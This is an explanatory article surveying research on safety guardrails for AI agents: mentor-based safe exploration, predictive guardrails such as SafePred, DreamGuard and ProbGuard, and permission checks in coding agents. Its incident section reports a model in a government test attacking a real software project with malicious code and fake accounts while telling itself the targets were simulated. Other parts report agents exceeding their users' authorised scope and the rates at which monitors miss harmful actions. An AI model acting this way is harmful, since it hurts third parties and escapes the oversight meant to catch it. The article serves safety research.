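Such an agent would avoid trying anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, choose its action. It is more likely to ask the mentor when the mentor's way of acting might earn much more reward than its own cautious plan. It always asks when every plan would earn nothing in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

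Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the list contains a twin of the true world in which all reward stops once the event occurs. Until then, the twin predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and causing the event looks worthless. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

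(1 − β) / w,

where w is the twin's probability at the start. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. But if w is one in a million, β has to be at least 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. The agent would also avoid harmless novelties.

The theorems assume that the true world is on the agent's list of models, that the mentor's policy is on a similar list, and that a program with limited time and memory could recognise the event. They do not rule out the mentor causing the event. The performance results hold only in the long run, and computing the agent's choices is intractable except for very simple lists of models.

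In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that doesn't use a list of world models. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It never learns how risky its own actions were. The researchers compare its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps with the mentor's.

The first result is that the problem can't be solved in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero, there are cases in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that an answer about one reveals nothing about the others. With more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

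The agent can do better if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the usual, risk-free setting. The algorithm gives more weight to candidate policies that match the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

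The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on this share after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After a million steps, this factor is 10% for n = 1 but 72% for n = 10. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that a robot will become self-sufficient within any practical time.

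The result also assumes what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. Black ice and wet stone break this assumption if they look nearly identical to the agent but require different actions. The mentor must also be available at every step, answer before the robot reaches the water, and nearly always be right. The researchers suggest that it may be better not to use the agent where no such mentor exists.

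## How do language-model agents predict the consequences of an action?

A few numbers describe where a parcel robot is, and it chooses among a few movements. A language-model agent instead types commands, clicks and sends messages. Its action can be almost any string of text, and the state of even one computer includes every file, setting, running program and logged-in account. Nobody can list those states in advance, so the method that produced a shield for the water tank can't be applied directly. The same command can also be harmless or disastrous depending on the situation. Deleting a folder, for example, is routine if a backup exists.

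Many designs get their forecasts from a language model, whose training text contains a lot about what commands and buttons do. A *predictive guardrail* forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposed action and can warn about it or block it. A *reactive guardrail* checks only whether the action looks safe at that moment.

### Harm that surfaces later

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to set up a Python project. The instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which is a separate copy of Python for one project. The agent gets the code running by changing the version of Python that the whole system uses. The change looks like a harmless upgrade, but it breaks package managers and critical services that depend on the old version. Repairing the damage can require reinstalling the operating system.

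Sometimes the harm depends on a task that the agent finished earlier. In an example from *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an agent has set up software that computes the lighting of a 3D scene and needs the current graphics driver. The agent then plans to install a newer driver to train a model. The update looks harmless unless the guardrail connects it to the earlier setup.

Risk can also build up over several steps of ordinary office work before any single action does damage. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds a confidential internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later publishes it by creating a public link.

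Such risks are hard to detect early. Xiong and colleagues tested their guardrail on LPS-Bench, a set of long computer tasks with risks in the planning. When the guardrail monitored only the first quarter of each run, the agent still behaved unsafely in 49.8% of cases, compared with 7.5% when the guardrail monitored the whole run.

### SafePred puts the forecast into words

SafePred, which Chen and colleagues released in February 2026, uses a general language model as its world model. It works as follows:

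1. Before the task, a language model turns safety documents into a list of short policies and merges any duplicates. The list also includes a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. At each step, the agent proposes one or more actions.
3. The world model receives each proposed action, along with a text description of the screen, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and its most recent steps.
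4. The world model describes what will change on the screen straight away. It then describes the long-term effect, such as whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or makes a change that nobody can undo.
5. It names any policies that the action would violate and explains why. SafePred converts the violations into a risk score.
6. If at least one action has a score within the threshold, the agent carries out one of those. Otherwise, SafePred returns the explanation and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

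The world model predicts the long-term effect directly, without simulating the steps in between. A robot's planner would instead predict 15 steps one after another. Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable here because the environment can change, or an attacker can interfere, at any step. Direct prediction avoids the errors that build up in a rollout, but it leaves no intermediate states that somebody could check.

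In one SafePred example, an agent has to write and test a script that makes a folder read-only. The test requires an administrator's password, and the world model predicts that the agent will guess "password". It predicts that the login will fail in the short term and that, in the long term, a password written into a command could end up in a log or a saved script. The action gets a risk score of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7, so SafePred advises the agent to stop at the prompt and let the user type the password. The agent then waits, an action that scores 0.

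In all four of the researchers' detailed examples, the rejected action scores exactly 0.8 and the corrected one scores 0. The score therefore seems to work more like a label than a probability, so a designer couldn't use it to enforce a limit of one accident in 1,000 runs.

"Risk" also has an unusually broad meaning in SafePred. In two of the four examples, the only policy violated is the general rule about serving the task. One agent keeps clicking the same button without making progress, and the other is about to fix a security hole in a way that would break the program. SafePred corrects clumsy actions as well as dangerous ones, which helps explain why it increases the number of tasks completed.

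### How well SafePred worked

Chen and colleagues used the OS-Harm tests, which give an agent tasks on a desktop computer, and the WASP tests, which plant malicious instructions in GitHub and Reddit content. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones. A larger language model, Qwen3-Max, made the predictions. Another language model judged whether each run followed the safety policies.

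The danger came from either the agent's own poor judgement or an attacker's instructions on the screen (prompt injection). The researchers selected 44 OS-Harm tasks in which the agent's errors could cause long-term harm, for example by making later problems harder to detect. Each cell shows the figure without a guardrail first, then the figure with SafePred.

| Tasks | Followed the policies | Completed the task |
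|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, long-term risk (agent's own errors only) | 93.2% → 100% | 22.7% → 25% |
| OS-Harm, short-term risk (all the prompt injections and the remaining errors) | 82.1% → 98.2% | 21.4% → 42.9% |
| OS-Harm, all tasks | 87% → 99% | 22% → 35% |
| WASP (prompt injections only) | 54.8% → 97.6% | 63.1% → 97.6% |

The 25% in the first row is a correction of the paper's 35%, which is the result for all OS-Harm tasks. The other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 without the guardrail.

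Most of the improvement therefore came from tests that involve attacks, where the danger is already on the screen. On the tasks with long-term risk, SafePred prevented three violations. A simple safety reminder in the agent's prompt prevented the same three, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback, prevented none on balance, and the agent completed three tasks. SafePred's advantage on these tasks was that it prevented violations without stopping the agent from working. Without the long-term prediction, compliance fell back to about 93%, again a difference of only three tasks.

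Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests mostly check for immediate violations and represent delayed harm poorly. A test closer to the Python example would need to keep the computer running after the agent finishes and check whether its other services still work.

The forecasts also make the agent slower and more expensive to run. The average number of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) rose from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task, and the average running time roughly tripled. A cheaper version uses a model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on about 1,500 predictions from larger models. With this model, the agent followed the policies in 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so these figures are weak evidence of how the agent would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

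### Other ways to use a language forecast

Xiong and colleagues train one model both to summarise what will probably happen and to judge safety from that summary. They reward summaries that match what actually happens next and lead to correct judgements. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the predicted next screen in words before each action by an agent that operates a phone. Its model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about future screens correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions to remove potentially harmful tools from the agent's list before the agent chooses one, somewhat like a pre-shield.

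### DreamGuard keeps a running score

A large language model takes seconds to make each forecast, and the record it has to read grows with every step. DreamGuard, which Lin and colleagues released in August 2026, replaces the written forecast with a small recurrent network. The network carries a fixed-size latent state from step to step, so a check takes about as long at the hundredth action as at the first.

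A language model with 4 billion parameters converts the task, the current observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network then predicts the latent state that would follow the action. Two small harm predictors take that state as input. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and the other whether the run so far is leading towards harm.

During training, the network first learns to predict a numerical summary of what the agent will observe next. It then learns from runs in which the first hazardous step is labeled. The target for accumulating risk is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and zero earlier. A weak signal three steps before the harm therefore counts as partly correct.

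Because the accumulating-risk score can jump around, DreamGuard smooths it in two ways. It takes the plain average of the last few scores, and it also keeps a running average:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current score.

With β close to 1, old evidence fades slowly. The guardrail then combines the immediate-hazard score p₁, the running average p₂ and the recent average p₃ using a rule called *noisy-or*:

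S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃).

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each score counts. Suppose that the immediate-hazard score is 0.3, the running average is 0.4 because the agent took some worrying steps earlier, and the recent average is 0.2. If every weight is 1,

S = 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.664,

or about 0.66. Several moderate warnings can thus add up to a strong one. If the three scores were the probabilities of independent accidents, S would be the chance of at least one. They aren't independent, since two of them are averages of the same series, so S is better read as an index of concern.

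DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score alone reaches one threshold. Otherwise, it puts the action on hold if the combined score reaches a second threshold, and lets it go ahead if not. With a hold threshold of 0.6, DreamGuard would hold the action in the example even though no single score exceeds 0.4. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from safe runs, using a conformal method like UNISafe's.

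DreamGuard and SafePred handle different kinds of delay. DreamGuard's accumulating-risk score covers the steps that lead up to a hazardous action, as in the file-sharing case. In the Python case, a single action causes harm that appears later. DreamGuard would flag that action only if it had been trained to treat such changes as hazardous, whereas SafePred's language model might predict the consequence from general knowledge. SafePred can also suggest a better action, while DreamGuard only interrupts.

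### How well DreamGuard worked

On SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk accumulates over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm on 3.7% of safe ones. But its training data also came from SafetyDrift. Every tested guardrail's detection and false-alarm rates are multiples of 1/27, so the test probably included only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On ASSE-Security, a different set that covers dangers such as data leaks and unauthorised access, DreamGuard's early-intervention rate was 34.8%.

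DreamGuard's successful warnings on SafetyDrift came an average of 3.6 steps before the harm. Since its training targets reach back only three steps from the harm, some warnings must have come at steps where the target was zero. DreamGuard may partly have been detecting risky kinds of task rather than signs that harm was near.

One run that the researchers describe step by step also fits poorly with the idea that risk accumulates gradually. In it, an agent has to replace a vulnerable software library. DreamGuard's combined score reaches 0.341 at the second action, falls to 0.007 by the seventh and jumps to 0.921 at the eighth, a request to an outside website that the labels mark as the first hazardous step. DreamGuard stopped the request in time, but its earlier scores had not indicated danger.

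Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a working agent, GPT-5.1, on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases from ASSE-Security with simulated tools. The safety rate on the unsafe cases rose from 18.75% without a guardrail to 72.92% with DreamGuard, leaving 13 of the 48 with unsafe outcomes. Task utility on the harmless cases fell from 94.23% to 90.38%, a loss of two cases. The next best guardrail had the same utility but reached 66.67% safety, three fewer safe outcomes than DreamGuard.

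Each check took 25 milliseconds on average across four benchmarks, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred. In the test with the working agent, SafePred reached 41.67% safety and 67.31% utility, far below the results Chen and colleagues reported. The teams used different tasks, and SafePred depends heavily on how clearly its policies define harm, so the gap doesn't show which result is more typical.

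### ProbGuard counts what the agent usually does

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, avoids dealing with an endless number of states by having an expert define a few. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The expert reduces every situation to one of at most eight states, using three yes-or-no questions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

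ProbGuard then records the agent's behavior and counts its moves between states. In the example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" lead to "stove on, agent in the kitchen", or about 17%. Proportions like this one serve as the probabilities in a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program uses the chain to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe from its present state onward. If that probability is 0.86 and the required minimum is 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes.

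SafePred and DreamGuard judge a particular proposed action, while ProbGuard estimates where the agent's usual behaviour will lead. Unlike SafePred's score, ProbGuard's output is a real probability within its model, but the model can be wrong about rare events. To avoid treating unobserved moves as impossible, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every move that the expert considers possible. If four moves are possible from a state with 184 recorded moves, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. That number comes from the added 1 and would be the same whether the true chance was one in 300 or one in a million.

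Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 recorded runs per task and set the required probability of staying safe at 0.9.

| Response when the probability is too low | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the agent's prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
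| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Stopping the agent prevented more harm than warning it, but also prevented most of the useful work. A warned agent could correct itself, for example by turning off the stove before leaving, but it could also ignore the warning. With stored results, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

The researchers also applied ProbGuard to a driving system that does not use a language model. It gave up to 38.66 seconds' warning of a collision, but only at a threshold at which it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario they tested. At a threshold with no false alarms, it gave 12.57 seconds' warning in the same collision scenario and only 0.34 seconds in another.

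ProbGuard can come with a statistical guarantee, but the strongest version would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for the household tasks, far more than 30. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a poor choice of states. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues warn that states that are too coarse can leave out delayed effects. In the Python example, an expert could add questions about whether the system's Python version has changed and whether any service depends on the old one, but would need to have already foreseen the harm to know to add them.

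## Do those predictions make language-model agents safer?

The SafePred and DreamGuard papers measured how safely an agent behaved with the whole guardrail in place. Those results don't show whether the forecasts were right, or whether their content improved the agent's behavior. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these two questions separately.

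### Optional advice and enforced checks

The researchers used two test environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools and data the agent may use and where information may go. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no forecasts. In the second, it could query a world model about the consequences of a planned action but was free to ignore the forecast. In the third, a gate blocked proposed actions whose forecast risk was too high, and the agent had to revise them. The world model was the same language model as the agent, and it predicted consequences directly, as SafePred's does.

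Each cell in the table gives the results with no forecast, with optional advice, and with the enforced check, in that order. Safety adherence is a score out of 100 that drops when the agent breaks a rule. Task completion, also out of 100, includes credit for partly finished work. Confirmed safe success is the share of household runs in which the agent finished the task and the benchmark's checks confirmed that it did so safely.

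| Agent | Safety adherence (digital) | Task completion (digital) | Confirmed safe success (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

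The enforced check raised safety adherence in the digital workflows for all four agents, but three of them completed less of their work. GLM had both the largest gain in safety adherence (10 points) and the largest drop in completion (8 points). The check also used many more tokens, because every blocked action led to a revision and another forecast. Averaged over the agents, a digital task took about 850,000 tokens with the check, 6.3 times the 135,000 it took without. Household tasks took about three times as many tokens with the check as without it.

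In the household tasks, the enforced check raised Gemini's score by nearly 13 points and lowered the scores of the other three models. The drops for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra are too small to mean much. Qwen's percentages match a set of 161 tasks, which would make its drop a single task. GPT-5.6-Terra's score fell by 1.5 points, but it had fallen by 5.5 points under optional advice even though the agent never asked for a forecast, so scores evidently vary by several points for other reasons. GLM's 7-point drop and Gemini's gain are harder to attribute to chance.

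Without forecasts, the household agents finished between 78% and 99% of the tasks, but at most 28% of runs counted as confirmed safe successes.

### Forecasts that agents ignore or misread

Optional advice did little to improve safety, and it lowered Qwen's safety adherence by 3.4 points. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the world model, adherence fell by 5.9 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash and 4.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

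One reason is that the agents consulted the world model in only 25% to 47% of digital runs and at most 16% of household runs. When they consulted it in digital runs, they changed their next action about nine times in ten. But the recorded rate at which these consultations made an unsafe action safe was between zero and 20%, depending on the model.

The agents also treated forecasts as permission. In one run, an agent was about to file a compliance report it had drafted, a step it described as irreversible. It requested a forecast, received a risk score of zero, and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule. In another run, the advice included both a risk score of zero and an instruction to come up with a safer action. The agent took this as approval and went ahead with its original plan.

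Better forecasts would not necessarily fix this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that was always right, a copy of the environment where they could try an action before taking it for real. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and moving objects with a robot arm. The researchers also tested agents on questions about images, with predictions from a video generator.

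Of nine models that could process images, some consulted the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Most models did slightly worse on the interactive tasks when they had access to the simulator, though the GPT-5 family did not. Larger GPT models consulted it less, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the models' confidence in their own reasoning. The team traced most of the losses to badly posed queries, misread results and failure to use the results when choosing the next action. The tests measured task success, not harm. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may use a simulator better.

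### How good were the forecasts?

To judge the forecasts on their own, Zhao and colleagues stopped each recorded run at some action and had seven models predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. Counting the current action as the first, the models predicted up to the sixth action in the digital workflows and the third in the household tasks.

Several models had high accuracy but low risk recall, which was possible because most recorded actions broke no rule. Some models with lower overall accuracy found more of the risky actions, so choosing the most accurate model could produce a worse guardrail.

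Recall often dropped after the first action, even where accuracy hardly changed. The models also became worse at naming a rule that an action would break. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall when it predicted directly, and some models partly recovered at later steps in the household tasks.

Simulating intermediate steps did not reliably improve predictions. For Qwen3.5-27B at the sixth action, with the full safety rules in its prompt, step-by-step prediction was more accurate than direct prediction but had lower recall. Access to the full rules tended to help more than simulation did. With only general safety guidance or rules extracted from other tasks, predictions for household tasks often had high accuracy but low recall.

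Part of the decline may come from how the test worked. To predict the sixth action's risk, a model also had to predict what the agent would do before then, which depends on the agent as well as on the world. The test also scored each action separately. If a model predicted a leak at the fourth action and it came at the fifth, that counted as one false alarm and one miss, even though a guardrail could have used the warning.

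### Changing what the forecast contains

The enforced check might improve safety because the agent learns from the forecast or because the gate stops some actions. Zhao and colleagues separated these effects by altering the forecasts before the agent and the gate received them.

Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names. A normal forecast would flag the disclosure and recommend removing the names first. In one altered version, the researchers gave the gate the original verdict but gave the agent an irrelevant remark, such as that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed the whole forecast, labeling the report safe to publish with the names in it and harmless actions unsafe. They also replaced the forecast with a real result by running the action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment, and checking what happened.

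These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows:

| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Original verdict, irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed forecasts gave the highest safety score because the agent got so little done. The gate blocked the actions that the world model predicted to be safe, so the agent could hardly act and had few chances to break a rule. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for task completion. A safety score is therefore nearly meaningless without a completion score.

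With irrelevant explanations, the gate still had the original verdict and could still block the right actions, so Zhao and colleagues go a little far in taking the result as a sign that agents don't faithfully use what forecasts contain. The result better supports a narrower conclusion about Qwen, that its safety came from blocking and the explanation helped it find a permitted way to finish. Without a relevant explanation, Qwen's task completion fell by 10.5 points. GLM showed a similar pattern, but Gemini became both less safe and less productive, so its safety depended partly on the explanation.

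The effect of sandbox results also differed between agents. Qwen and GLM were about as safe with sandbox results as with ordinary forecasts. Gemini's safety adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its task completion rose slightly. Wrong forecasts had apparently limited Gemini's performance, while the other two had some further problem. All three agents still broke some rules. A sandbox result covers only what the available checks can detect about one action, and the agent can still go wrong at the next step.

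In one household run with ordinary forecasts, a correct warning did not prevent an unsafe action. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecast included a suggestion to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip could not be switched off in the simulator. The agent then proposed pouring again. The world model's second forecast still included the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through. The run failed both its safety check and its task.

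Other agents anticipated a danger without a forecast. One recognized the risk of a shock in its own reasoning and switched off the electric fan before cleaning it. A forecast from a copy of the same model may add little for agents like that.

### Recognising harm and causing it anyway

The four agents in this study were not the strongest models available in late 2026. Stronger models may well make better predictions, but an incident with one of them suggests that they may not act on what they can predict.

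In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model instead attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general-release models.

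Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. While working on the task, it often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

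In the replays, the targets were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct, even if its reasons were not. In July, the same kind of reasoning had led it to attack a real person's project. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

Tang, Li and colleagues measured a similar gap in older models, which recognised a risk in nearly every abstract description but seldom avoided it during a task. In both cases the model could judge the harm correctly when asked about it separately. This is a reason to use a gate that assesses the harm separately and can block the action, rather than advice that the agent may find reasons to ignore. The gate would have to disregard the agent's justifications, which might otherwise sway its assessment too.

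### Error rates of checks in everyday use

Anthropic built a similar check for Claude Code, its programming agent. In "auto mode", a second language model reviews actions that could do real damage, such as most shell commands. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. It is instructed to judge an action by its real-world effect, but it doesn't simulate the future.

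Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a version of the check that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fast first stage, tuned for caution, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. A slower second stage reviewed the flagged actions and reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4%, but it also cleared some actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true share missed after both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

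In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

In practice, the alternative to an automated check is a person who approves or rejects each request. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did programming work during which one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may underestimate how well people review requests in their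 own work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The same article reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other content, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But attempts on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no check, so the models' own resistance prevented nearly all the attacks in that test.

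Reading a command doesn't always reveal the harm it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that did exactly what the user had asked for and that Claude Code's check allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. The paper's method first runs each command in a sandbox, then gives the approving model a short report of what changed. This method blocked both commands, and in each case the agent used the stated reason to find a safe way to finish. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

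Other harm depends on whether the agent has permission to act, which no forecast of an action's effects can determine. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check allows it.

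| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These rates are much worse than Anthropic's because the benchmark deliberately leaves the limits vague. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule against them. A stronger checking model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. With the stronger model, Claude Code missed one of the same 24 actions instead of ten, but only because the model refused to answer every time the second stage called it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

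The checks did far better when Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch. They approved between 8% and 26% of the same forbidden actions and blocked no more than 3% of permitted ones. Some of the remaining errors were actions that a check approved despite judging them poorly authorised. In one run, the Codex check gave that rating to 76 of the 84 forbidden actions but approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

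Adding the sentence changed the agents' behavior even more than the checks did. The researchers reran all 128 tasks with each product, and no agent proposed a forbidden action in those 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be.
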